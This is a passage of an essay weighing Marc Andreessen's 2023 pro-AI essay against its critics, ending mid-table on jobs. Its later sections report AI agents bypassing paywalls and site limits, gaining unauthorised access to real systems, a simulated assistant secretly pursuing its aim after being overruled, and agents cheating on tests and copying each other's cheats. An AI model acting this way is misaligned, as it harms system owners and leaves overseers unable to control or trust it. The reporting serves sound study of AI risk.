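# Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World" and its rebuttals

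## The June 2023 essay and its charges against people who warn about AI

Marc Andreessen, an American venture capitalist, published *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of nearly 7,000 words, on his firm's website on 6 June 2023. He argues that artificial intelligence can improve almost everything people care about, that most fears about it are mistaken, and that companies should build it as fast as they can. He also spends a good part of the essay on the people who hold those fears, claiming that they are in a moral panic, that some of them stand to profit from it, and that the most alarmed belong to a cult. Critics responded within weeks, including some who did not think AI would kill anyone.

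Andreessen co-created Mosaic, an early web browser, while at the University of Illinois, and then co-founded Netscape, which AOL bought for $4.2 billion. In 2009 he and Ben Horowitz founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in young and growing technology companies in fields including AI, health care, cryptocurrency, financial technology and games. His profile on the firm's site, a16z's *Marc Andreessen*, also lists a seat on the board of Meta. The firm managed more than $100 billion as of April 2026, according to a16z's *Who We Are*. Horowitz (2026) announced in *Why Are We Here?* that it had raised over $15 billion in new funds that January.

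### The spring of 2023

Public worry about AI rose quickly in the months before the essay. Asterisk's editors recalled in *Why Worry?* that in January 2023 they had expected to struggle to interest anyone outside a small circle of professional worriers. A few months later, Time had run a cover story on the subject, and the British prime minister was calling AI an existential risk, meaning one that could cause human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. In late March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged a Senate subcommittee to regulate the technology and offered to cooperate on the laws (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save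 the world’*).

On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who ran three of the leading AI companies, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the methods those companies use. The people who wrote the standard AI textbook also signed, as did professors at Chinese universities and researchers who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. Nobody from Meta's leadership signed. IT Brew (2023) noted that the most conspicuous absentee was Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta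 and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio.

Andreessen's essay came out a week later. He explained why he wrote it at the end of June, in *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, which Ben Thompson published in his technology newsletter, Stratechery. He said that technology companies have a duty to explain what they do, but that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels. He thought the people demanding laws were too hysterical to think clearly about them, and he felt he "couldn't just let that continue".

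### The argument and the plan

Andreessen bases his positive case for AI on the benefits of human intelligence. Smarter people, he writes, do better at almost everything social scientists have measured, from health and income to settling conflicts, and over millennia intelligence has produced science, medicine and modern living standards. He argues that AI can add to that intelligence and so should improve the same things. He imagines a patient tutor for every child, an assistant for every scientist and artist, and advisers for military commanders that would lower the death toll of wars. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, objected that people have also used intelligence to build weapons, and that a country at war often wants to kill many people and would welcome AI's help.

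Andreessen then takes up five fears in turn: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, produce crippling inequality, or help bad people do bad things. He rejects all but the fear of misuse, for which he thinks existing laws and defensive uses of AI are the answer. To these he adds a danger of his own, that China and not the West will come to dominate AI. The essay ends with a plan in five points:

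1. Big AI companies may build as fast and aggressively as they can, but the government must not protect them from competition.
2. Startups may do the same, with no government help and no protected giants in their way.
3. Open-source AI should face no regulatory barriers at all. In practice this mostly means open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.
4. Governments and companies together should use AI for defence against misuse, and also against disease, malnutrition and climate change.
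5. The West should put its companies, scientists and governments to work on winning global dominance in AI, "including ultimately inside China itself".

The last two points of the plan require a good deal from the state, which is supposed to keep out of the way in the first three. Jacobs concluded, unkindly, that Andreessen welcomes government when it pays people like him but not when it regulates them. A kinder reading is that he wants the state to buy and use AI without deciding who may build it, as many people do with computers. Still, the plan never calls for anyone to slow down, which makes sense only if the fears about AI are as empty as Andreessen holds. Much therefore depends on his case against the people who hold those fears.

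### Moral panic

A moral panic is a socially spread alarm that is out of proportion to the danger. Andreessen argues from history that AI has set one off. He says people also feared that electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet would destroy society, and he points readers to Pessimists Archive, a project that documents such alarms. If he is right, the loudness of the alarm in 2023 was poor evidence of danger, and legislators would have been wise to ignore it. But the two sides disagree about how large the danger is, and that would have to be settled before anyone could call the alarm disproportionate.

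The history might still serve as a base rate, since it is sensible to start out doubting a new prediction of ruin if nearly all past ones failed. Jacobs asked whether anyone has ever correctly predicted a bad outcome from a technology and, if so, where those people are in the archive. It is a good question, because a collection of failed alarms is little help in estimating how often alarms fail. Physicians who objected in the 1920s to putting lead in petrol, for instance, were right. Extinction makes the rate even harder to estimate, because no surviving society could have a correct prediction of its own extinction on record.

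Andreessen concedes that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes and that a panic can form around "a legitimate concern". He argues that hysteria makes the real concern harder to deal with. That is a reasonable claim about the politics of 2023, and it is compatible with AI being very dangerous. Jacobs complained that Andreessen grants that some technologies turned out badly but names none of them in that passage.

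Andreessen also told Stratechery a story that fits his thesis less well than he seems to have thought. Early in 2020, a16z took Covid seriously before most American companies did and put up signs forbidding handshakes. He said news outlets responded by accusing the firm of xenophobia, and he offered this as an example of journalists' hysteria. But in this story a small group also raised an alarm about something unfamiliar, and others attributed the alarm to the group's bad character. The group was right that the disease was serious, though wrong about touch, which he now thinks hardly mattered.

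### Baptists and bootleggers

The second charge uses the "Bootleggers and Baptists" model, which the economist Bruce Yandle named in 1983. It describes two kinds of people who push for a restriction, and its standard example is Prohibition in the United States. Baptists are sincere reformers who believed that alcohol was ruining the country. Their counterparts today believe that AI threatens human existence; "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it", Andreessen writes. Bootleggers are opportunists who profit from the restriction itself, as smugglers did when legal sales stopped. In AI, he means chief executives who would earn more if regulation created a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from startups and open-source competitors.

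Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win because they are cynical and the Baptists are naive. The result is regulatory capture, in which rules serve the established companies they were supposed to restrain. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks took over the effort, and he says they are now much larger.

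The banking example is weak evidence of capture. Banks can grow after a law passes without having captured it, and some of the growth came before the law, when JPMorgan Chase took over Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual in the rescues of 2008. Andreessen doesn't identify provisions that the big banks wanted and that hurt their smaller competitors, which he would need to do to show capture. But companies do lobby for rules that their rivals can't afford to follow. Altman's suggestions to the senators included an agency that would license the most capable AI systems, and even someone unfamiliar with Andreessen might have wondered which companies would get the licences.

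This is the best of his charges, but it doesn't show that there is no risk or that no rule could be worth having. He says himself that Baptists end up as cover for bootleggers "even when the Baptists are right". His model is about what happens to a reform once it enters politics, so someone could accept all of it and still believe that AI may well kill everyone. That person would have more reason than anyone to worry about regulatory capture, since a rule written to protect OpenAI's market share might do nothing about the danger. The charge gives people drafting a rule reason to check who can comply with it, who gains from it, and whether it addresses the risk at all.

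### Paid "doomers" and the investor's own stake

Andreessen next stretches the category to include universities, think tanks, activist groups and the media. "If you are paid a salary or receive grants to foster AI panic", he writes, "you are probably a Bootlegger". But a bootlegger in the original model profits from the restriction. A professor who studies the risks of AI draws the same salary whether or not Congress passes anything, and gains nothing when a startup fails to get a licence. People who study a hazard for a living do have some incentive to find it large, but that is a weaker claim, and it also applies to epidemiologists and bridge inspectors. Jacobs followed one of the links Andreessen gives to support the charge and found researchers already employed at Stanford who had studied AI and reported many benefits and some causes for concern. He said describing them as paid attackers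 was "a plain old lie".

Andreessen then writes that it is not enough to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", and that one should consider the arguments on their merits. Jacobs's main complaint is that he goes back to calling people names. This is slightly unfair, because Andreessen first spends a few paragraphs on two arguments about extinction, that AI has no goals because it is not alive and that the people who fear it have no testable hypothesis. He then announces that he will do something he would "normally not do" and question his opponents' motives, though Jacobs points out that he had already been doing so. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a rejoinder from another venture firm, also objects that he psychoanalyses the people who raise concerns and doesn't address the issue.

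One of the motives Andreessen alleges is vanity. When Robert Oppenheimer spoke of his guilt over the atomic bomb, the mathematician John von Neumann is supposed to have replied that some people confess guilt "to claim credit for the sin". Andreessen thinks this explains why people who build and fund AI also warn about it, and he advises watching what they do. Their behavior does need explaining, since someone who thinks a product might end humanity has an obvious reason not to make it. The builders usually answer that others would make it anyway, less carefully. That answer may be convenient, but it is consistent, and it would explain their behavior without vanity. Andreessen's explanation also doesn't cover signatories of the May statement who had no part in building AI, such as the cryptographer Martin Hellman.

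In the interview, Andreessen gave another reason to discount the inventors. He said nuclear physicists were superb at physics but "catastrophically bad at predicting societal impact", so technical eminence doesn't make someone a reliable judge of what a technology will do to the world. Thompson asked why anyone should then listen to the co-founder of Netscape on the same subject. Andreessen answered that he was only one voice among many and was not the one making sweeping forecasts. Thompson replied that Andreessen seemed to make quite sweeping ones about the benefits.

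The remaining motive Andreessen alleges is money. He describes a whole profession of AI safety experts and risk researchers who "are paid to be doomers, and their statements should be processed appropriately". Whether this is fair depends on the kind of statement. Anyone can check a published argument, whatever the researcher's salary. But when a researcher only testifies to being worried, the listener has to rely on the researcher's judgement and honesty, so it is proper to ask about incentives. The extinction statement was almost entirely testimony, since it contained no reasoning and drew its force from the list of signatories. Its short preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), presented it as a way to "open up discussion". It was therefore legitimate to respond to that document by asking what the signatories stood to gain, but the question was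 a weaker response to the books and papers in which some of them had set out their reasons.

The test applies to Andreessen as well. Jacobs argues, with some heat, that Andreessen makes more money the more AI succeeds and shows no curiosity about this in the essay. In March 2023 his firm, a16z, led a $150 million investment in Character.AI, a maker of chatbot companions, according to *a16z Led $150M Series A of Character.AI* (2023), an announcement by Gunderson Dettmer, the law firm that handled the deal. TechCrunch's *OpenAI closes $300M share sale at $27B-29B valuation* reports that a16z was also among the venture firms that together bought just over $300 million of OpenAI's shares.

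If regulation had been about to turn the leading AI companies into a protected cartel, OpenAI would have been in it, and a16z, which had a stake in OpenAI, would have owned part of the cartel. The firm's many startups would have been shut out. So it is not obvious whether Andreessen stood to gain or lose from licensing, though he clearly stood to gain if people were not afraid of AI. Point Nine also makes its money from technology investments, yet it took the other side. Everybody in the dispute has motives, and they predict people's opinions only loosely. Andreessen more or less said so to Thompson, who had admitted he was wary of investors "talking their book", that is, praising whatever they own. Andreessen replied with heavy irony that other guests were of course pure as the driven snow. It was a fair answer, and AI safety researchers could have given him the same one when he questioned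 their motives.

### The cult charge

Andreessen writes that California has produced many cults and that "AI risk" has become one. He compares it to millenarian movements, whose members expect a sudden transformation of the world. He quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and adds his own interpretations in brackets. In his version, the coming transformation is the arrival of AI, the dramatic events that alone can change the world are bans on AI and airstrikes on data centres, and the believers' reward is to be "acknowledged to have been correct all along".

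The call for airstrikes comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has argued for decades that advanced AI would probably kill everyone. In March 2023 he proposed in Time an international ban on large training runs, which governments would enforce by bombing a rogue data centre if necessary. Andreessen presents this as a call for physical violence. The proposal is extreme, although any treaty that forbids something rests on some threat of force. Jacobs, who has no sympathy for Yudkowsky's position, objected that Andreessen treats him as typical when he is about as extreme as critics of AI get. The May statement had called only for governments to give the risk priority.

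Andreessen's charge that the AI risk movement is a cult has some basis. The community around Yudkowsky in the San Francisco Bay Area was small and intense, and some former members had written unhappily about their time in it. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed in 2022, had been one of the cause's wealthy donors. If the charge were true of that community, outsiders would have reason to discount its members' certainty, since people who spend all their time together tend to strengthen each other's convictions, but it would not make their forecast false. The charge also explains little about the views of Hinton, Bengio or Chinese professors of computer science, who formed them far from that community.

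The bracket method is flawed because it fits Andreessen's own essay too. He foresees a fundamental transformation of society, with an economy rising to "a material utopia". He describes a moral obligation to bring it about and a dark rival power to defeat, and he calls the engineers heroes, "every one". This doesn't show that he has founded a religion, because the template fits most people who think that a technology will change the world a great deal and that it matters what is done about it, and some of those people have been right. Jacobs, who sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, thought it telling that Andreessen could not produce a rational reply "even to that extreme a claim" and shouted about cults instead.

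### Mowshowitz's dial

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI and fears it could cause human extinction, tried to explain the essay more than rebut it. He thought Andreessen was intelligent and well-meaning but found his arguments oddly bad. In a June 2023 post called "The Dial of Progress", he theorized that the debate about extinction is shallow because people assume they have to be either for or against technological progress. He then presented the theory to the economist Russ Roberts in EconTalk's *Zvi Mowshowitz on AI and the Dial of Progress* (2023).

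Mowshowitz thought that Andreessen and the economist Tyler Cowen, who had just written a sceptical response to the extinction statement, were reasoning somewhat as if society had a single dial for how freely people may build anything, whether houses, power stations or AI. In this theory, turning the dial down makes society stagnate. Ideally, society would turn it up for nearly everything and make a narrow exception for technologies that could kill everyone, but public debate is too crude for exceptions, so any talk of danger turns the whole dial down. A person who cares about progress should therefore cheer for it by whatever means work. Whether a particular argument about AI is sound stops mattering, because the argument's purpose is to move the dial.

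He considered the picture of a dial incomplete but partly true, and compared it to the pandemic, when people mostly fought over whether to do more or less. He said he would turn such a dial up himself, even with the risks from AI included. He wanted a bargain in which people worried about extinction would campaign for building more of nearly everything other than AI, and the enthusiasts would stop using arguments they must know to be weak.

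One reader on Zvi's own site thought it more likely that Andreessen was "doing normal motivated reasoning", having reached his conclusion long before he looked at the arguments. Another pointed out that most people easily make an exception for superweapons, which they want regulated without thinking of that as opposing progress. Andreessen makes some exceptions too. He accepts that any platform will restrict some content, and he told Stratechery that if export controls could keep China years behind in advanced chips, "fair enough".

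Thompson had put something close to the dial theory to Andreessen. He asked whether Andreessen thought that the risk did not exist, that AI was inevitable anyway, or that a sensible middle path was politically impossible even if the risk was real. Andreessen said that he was an engineer, that these systems were mathematics and code which anyone could study, and that he found nothing in the doomers' books that resembled engineering or science. When Thompson summed this up as the view that those people were simply wrong, Andreessen agreed. A believer in the dial would presumably say the same in public, so the exchange cannot refute Mowshowitz. But it is the only direct testimony on the question, and taken at face value, it shows that Andreessen dismissed the danger because he did not believe in it.

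## Whether a program can have goals or escape control

Andreessen's reasons for disbelief take up two short paragraphs of a very long essay. He comes to them by way of Prometheus, Frankenstein and the Terminator, stories which he thinks inflame people's emotions about new technology and leave out its benefits. He then calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". A category error ascribes to a thing a property that things of its kind cannot have, as when someone asks what the number seven weighs. Andreessen doesn't number his premises, but the passage contains four claims:

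1. Living things want things because billions of years of evolution have primed them to fight for survival.
2. AI is not alive. It is mathematics, code and computers.
3. So AI has no goals, and it will not develop a mind of its own and decide to kill anyone.
4. People build AI, own it, use it and control it.

The second claim is true. The first and third depend on what it means to want something, and the fourth could be false even if the other three were true.

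### Wanting and pursuing

Wanting something can mean feeling a desire for it. Nobody knows how to establish whether a program feels anything, and Andreessen may well be right that none does. But wanting can also mean goal-directed behaviour, which is choosing actions because they lead to some outcome and changing them when something blocks the way. Chess programs have behaved like this for decades. A chess program will give up its queen to reach checkmate, and it can beat its opponent whether or not it feels a desire to win.

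A more current example is an AI agent, a language model connected to tools such as a web browser. Suppose someone asks an agent for a table of what twenty towns spend on road repairs. The model generates text, a surrounding program carries out any commands in that text, and the results are added to what the model reads next. Eighteen towns publish their figures, but the nineteenth charges a fee that the agent can't pay. The refusal becomes part of the text the model has to continue. During training, its developers ran it on many tasks and adjusted it to make behavior that led to finished tasks more likely. Giving up at the first obstacle seldom led to a finished task, so the model will probably try again. It may look for the same figures in a newspaper, which is acceptable. It may also find a gap in the town's restriction and fetch the figures without paying, if its training hasn't discouraged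 this strongly enough.

This account doesn't require the agent to feel anything. An observer can check that the behaviour is aimed at the table by blocking the second route to see whether the agent tries a third, or by supplying the missing figure to see whether it stops. A toaster fails this check because it doesn't look for another way to brown the bread when its lever jams. Andreessen is right that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will, but that doesn't show that AI can't have goals, because an agent can pass this check without being alive.

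The first premise is therefore too narrow. Evolution kept whatever helped creatures reproduce, and this produced creatures that pursue goals. Training keeps whatever raises a score. The two processes differ a great deal, but both can produce something that reaches an outcome by more than one route, even if a trained model need not end up pursuing the score itself. Andreessen has a stronger case against people who imagine an AI resenting its makers or craving power for its own sake. Evolution gave people those motives, and there is no obvious reason for a program to share them.

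The standard argument for worrying doesn't need such motives. Christoph Janz, who wrote Point Nine's reply, agreed with everything in the essay about AI's benefits but suggested that Andreessen's sentence about AI not being alive could win a prize for packing the most questionable assumptions into the least space. He gave the well-known example of an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which eventually converts all available matter, including people, into paperclips. Even without a survival instinct, such a system would have a reason to resist being switched off, since it can't make paperclips when it is off. Getting an AI system to pursue what its makers and users intend is called the alignment problem. The example shows that a harmless-sounding goal could be enough to make an AI dangerous, but not that real training produces anything so single-minded. Janz didn't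 try to show that, and mostly listed eminent people who share the concern and asked for a counterargument.

Jacobs found a different problem by comparing the passage with the essay's opening, where Andreessen promises every child a tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate". A few pages later, Andreessen says AI is only code and wants nothing, which Jacobs called a "bait and switch". The most charitable reading is that Andreessen means the tutor will behave patiently and compassionately, whether or not it feels anything. But if behaviour is what counts, a program could also be ruthless without feeling anything.

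### Ownership and control

Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had interviewed Andreessen earlier that year, published *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI* in June 2023. He agreed with much of the essay. He thought that people overstate the harm AI will do through misinformation and inequality, that naive regulation would probably do more harm than good, and that it would be bad for China to get ahead. But he disagreed with Andreessen about the fourth premise. He argued that people may fail to control AI models, especially as the models reach and surpass human level, and that Andreessen had dismissed this worry without engaging with it. He thought the worry applied to China too, since much of the harm from a Chinese lead would come from developers who gave no thought to alignment.

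He gives two examples of disasters that nobody intended, the meltdown at Chernobyl and the release of a pandemic from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The second example is shaky, since nobody has established that Covid came from the laboratory, but Chernobyl is enough to support his argument. The Soviet state built, owned and staffed the reactor, which had no goals, yet the operators lost control of it during a safety test in April 1986. So even if Andreessen were right that AI can't want anything, its owners might still lose control of it.

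The Chernobyl accident doesn't show that AI will also cause a disaster. Most machines whose makers mean no harm cause very little, and the damage from Chernobyl had limits. Patel added that AI is potentially more powerful than any human. Andreessen could reply that he promises only that AI will augment people's intelligence, but he also writes, while warning against censorship, that AI is "highly likely to be the control layer for everything in the world". If he is right, losing control of AI would be much worse than a reactor fire.

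Andreessen's defenders answered that a possible future system is not evidence about real ones. They argued that nuclear weapons exist and viruses can be shown to spread, but a program that outthinks people and escapes their control was still only an idea in 2023. Regulating AI on that basis, they said, would be like regulating lasers in case someone builds one that cuts through the Earth's core. Some added that making language models larger would no more turn them into such a program than making cars faster turns them into jets.

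This had some force as an argument about what the law should do in 2023, but it is a different and weaker argument than Andreessen's. He calls dangerous AI a category error, which would mean that no such system can ever exist and there is no need to check for one. Somebody does have to keep looking at what the newest systems do if dangerous AI is merely like the giant laser.

### Andreessen's answers when pressed

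Sam Harris, a writer and podcaster who had worried about AI for years, debated Andreessen on Harris's podcast in late June 2023. Harris had explained his concern in a 2016 talk by comparing people to ants. People don't hate ants, but they will destroy an anthill without a thought if it stands where they want to build. Harris worries that a very capable system could have an aim that people happen to obstruct, so an assurance that AI has no malice doesn't address his concern.

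In another podcast conversation about the essay, Aarthi and Sriram's *Marc Andreessen on AI saving us all*, the hosts brought up paperclips and the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Andreessen distinguished sophisticated capabilities from sophisticated intentions. He also said that "you can morally reason with an LLM [large language model] today".

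Both remarks are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile. If capabilities don't produce intentions, then the ability to discuss ethics doesn't produce good conduct. The second remark does weaken the crudest version of the paperclip story, in which a very clever machine doesn't know that people would object to becoming paperclips. Language models clearly represent what people would object to, but finding out whether they act on it requires observing their behavior.

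### A testable hypothesis

Andreessen also argues that the fear of extinction is unscientific. He asks, "What is the testable hypothesis?" and what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that danger was near. He complains that the usual answer is "You can't prove it won't happen!", and he is right that this does not answer his questions.

The claim that AI will cause human extinction is hard to test, because nobody would be around to record a positive result. But it can be broken into smaller hypotheses. Engineers do something similar when they assess a nuclear reactor without waiting for a meltdown. They estimate how often pumps and valves fail and work out which combinations of failures would be disastrous. One hypothesis about AI is that agents will break explicit restrictions that keep them from finishing a task. It would count against this if agents reliably stopped and reported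 the obstacle. Another is that such behaviour will become more dangerous or harder to detect as models grow more capable. It would count against this if a long run of increasingly capable models behaved well in tests they couldn't recognise as tests.

AI companies and outside evaluators now publish risk assessments that evidence could show to be partly false, though these don't settle how large the risk is. The *Risk Report* (August 2026) from Anthropic rests its case on separate claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It also lists ways Anthropic could be wrong. For example, models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, or models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had already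 published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk from agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

It is harder to say what would falsify Andreessen's own claim. If "AI doesn't have goals" means that AI feels no wants, nothing an AI does could count against it, and the claim can't be used to predict what AI will do. If it means that AI doesn't act in a goal-directed way, a single agent that keeps finding new routes to the same result refutes it. The claim that people control AI can also be tested, and by 2026 there was a fair amount of evidence about it.

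### What agents did in 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described four kinds of behaviour by Claude, the company's AI model. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, worked around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. The third kind closely resembles the case of the agent with the road-repair table. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal, but it cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

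Some earlier cases were more serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models were told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, which was false because of a configuration error. This partly excuses them, but Anthropic found that when researchers altered one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and still took offensive actions. The company searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar or worse cases and found no others.

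That search did not cover tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the same model internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The Institute was testing the model without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models, so this rate does not show how often this happens in ordinary use.

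These episodes count against the fourth premise, since the models acted on real systems without the system owners' permission. They also look very little like a machine uprising, because the trouble came from how the models pursued a goal that people had given them. In the four incidents that Anthropic assessed first, the models kept working on the assigned exercise, sometimes tried to end the task, and did not try to hide their actions or coordinate with other agents.

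In simulations, models have departed from their assigned goals. Anthropic calls it "agentic misalignment" when a model acts on its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) described a scenario in which Claude played Atlas, an internal assistant that finds conflicting results in a safety evaluation of a forthcoming model. Atlas told a fictional chief executive, who replied that he had decided to proceed. Atlas wrote back that it respected the decision but kept working behind the scenes, pursuing its aim after being ordered to drop it. However, the researchers had designed the scenario to provoke a conflict, and their instructions included doing the right thing "even when it's hard", so it is weak evidence of how often a model would do this unprompted. The scenario also complicates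 Andreessen's point about moral reasoning, since a model that takes ethics seriously may be harder to overrule.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The incidents are anecdotes, even if they come with transcripts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports a controlled test, with 17 preregistered experiments covering 20,111 agents, each a separate working session of a model. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special-casing the tests and told agents to abort and explain if they couldn't complete the task as specified, so an agent could pass only by cheating.

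In most of the experiments, agents could also open a shared record of their teammates' submissions, usually with a label showing whether the automatic check had accepted each one. The rates below are all for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, first round, with an empty record | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
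| A teammate's cheat that the check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat after review by another AI, which rejected nearly all of them | 34% |

The second row matters most for the argument about goals. In the first round, the agents had nothing to imitate, yet a third of them worked out for themselves how to pass a test they could not pass honestly, breaking a written rule to do so. That is goal-directed behaviour in the ordinary sense, and it needs no evolutionary history. Agents that cheated after seeing a cheat may simply have been imitating it, and Vaid accepts that the record may have spread the cheating partly by showing agents how to do it.

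But whatever these agents were pursuing was not much like a drive such as hunger, because it depended heavily on how their instructions were worded. Vaid traced the high first-round rate to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. With that sentence removed, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

How the cheating spread and faded also depended on what agents could see. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one persistent cheater in each, and let every agent see the work of six neighbours. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. Cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds where honest agents stayed silent, but had reached only 12% by then where they posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents in the networks followed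 the rule. In a smaller experiment, though, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

The models also differed from one another. When shown a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, which suggests that developers can train a model to stop at a restriction. Vaid warns against relying too heavily on the ranking of models, because other researchers, using a different set-up, found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most of the experiments Vaid had planted the first cheat, so the results don't show how often cheating starts in ordinary work.

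### From a broken rule to extinction

A program that fetches data without paying is very different from one that kills everyone. To do the latter, a system would need an aim that lasts beyond a single task and conflicts with human survival, and the ability to carry it out against people trying to stop it. Its developers would also have to miss the problem or fail to correct it. The 2026 evidence shows agents bypassing restrictions to pursue short-term goals, which is enough to refute the category-error argument. The evidence of lasting aims is slight and comes from staged tests, and there is no evidence that any system could defeat a determined human response.

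Outsiders who want to judge how far current models are from that depend heavily on what the companies show them. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's case about misalignment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access that the company described in a later announcement about independent evaluators. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing.

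Even a thorough review would cover only the models that exist at the time, and capabilities change as companies release new ones. Andreessen thought AI was safe because of the kind of thing it is, which stays the same from one model to the next. He has since offered a reason for calm that depends on timing. In a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), an April podcast, he argued that change will come more slowly than either utopians or doomers expect, because a world of eight billion people is messy.

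That is a forecast, and it can be checked against evidence. One measure of how quickly AI might advance is how much of the work of improving AI it can take over, and Anthropic has set an early-warning threshold for this. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

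## Social harm, jobs, inequality, misuse and China

The other dangers in Andreessen's essay don't require a machine to have goals. A chatbot could spread lies, put people out of work or help a thief while doing exactly what its owner wanted. His category-error argument would not rule out these dangers even if it were sound, so he answers them separately.

### Speech and the word "alignment"

The second fear on Andreessen's list is that AI will ruin society with harmful output, mainly hate speech and misinformation. He compares efforts to prevent this to content moderation on social media. He concedes that no platform can permit everything, since every country bans some content and nearly everyone objects to child pornography and incitement to violence. But he argues that once a company has a system for removing the worst material, officials and activists will never stop pressing it to remove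 more. He thinks the fight over AI will matter far more than the one over social media.

He calls this slippery slope "an inevitability", which has proved too strong. In January 2025 Meta, on whose board he sits, announced that it was ending its US fact-checking programme and relaxing its rules on hateful speech. The change came just after an election, so it fits the weaker claim that rules about speech follow political power. Fortune (2023) noted that he gave no specific example of censorship going too far with AI.

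Andreessen also says that people who feared extinction used the term "AI safety", and that it had recently given way to "AI alignment", used by people worried about social harms. This is mostly backwards. Researchers who feared extinction had for years used "alignment" to mean making an AI's goals match ours, and Point Nine's rejoinder used it in the same sense. One of Andreessen's links, visible in the copy that Jacobs annotated, leads to a page on alignment by the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter asking for a pause. People who studied bias and hate speech more often called their field AI ethics or fairness.

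Andreessen is right that the meanings of "alignment" had begun to blur. By 2023 companies were using the same training methods to make chatbots follow instructions and refuse offensive requests, and they called both alignment. But he asks "Whose human values?" as if that were the whole problem. Engineers also have to work out how to make a system reliably follow anyone's values, which would be hard even if everyone agreed about politics.

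WIRED replied that Andreessen attacks the policing of harm without denying the harm. Jacobs also complained that Andreessen never asks whether AI will cause social harm. He doubted that the people worried about AI were the people who wanted speech codes, since Yudkowsky "ain't exactly woke". He answered the slippery-slope argument with the maxim that the abuse of a thing is no argument against its use, and added that otherwise we could have no laws at all. A chatbot that encourages a depressed teenager to attempt suicide does harm regardless of one's view of Meta's moderators, and its maker can prevent that without taking a political side. Andreessen's warning is useful to anyone deciding who should write the rules for AI, but it doesn't answer the question he set himself.

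### Ten translators

Andreessen relies on standard economics for his argument about jobs. He says people who think machines will use up all the work commit the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. New technology lets firms produce more with less, so prices fall. Customers spend the money they save on other things, and the firms that make those things hire people. Fortune (2023) reported that he called this the equivalent of "giving consumers a raise" in a podcast that July.

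Suppose ten translators each produce 10 pages a day and charge $20 a page. AI then doubles each translator's output to 20 pages a day. Whether they keep their jobs depends on what happens to the price and how many more pages customers want.

| Case | Price per page | Pages sold per day | Translators needed | Sales per translator per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $20 | 100 | 10 | $200 |
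| Price falls, demand rises a lot | $12 | 250 | 12.5 | $240 |
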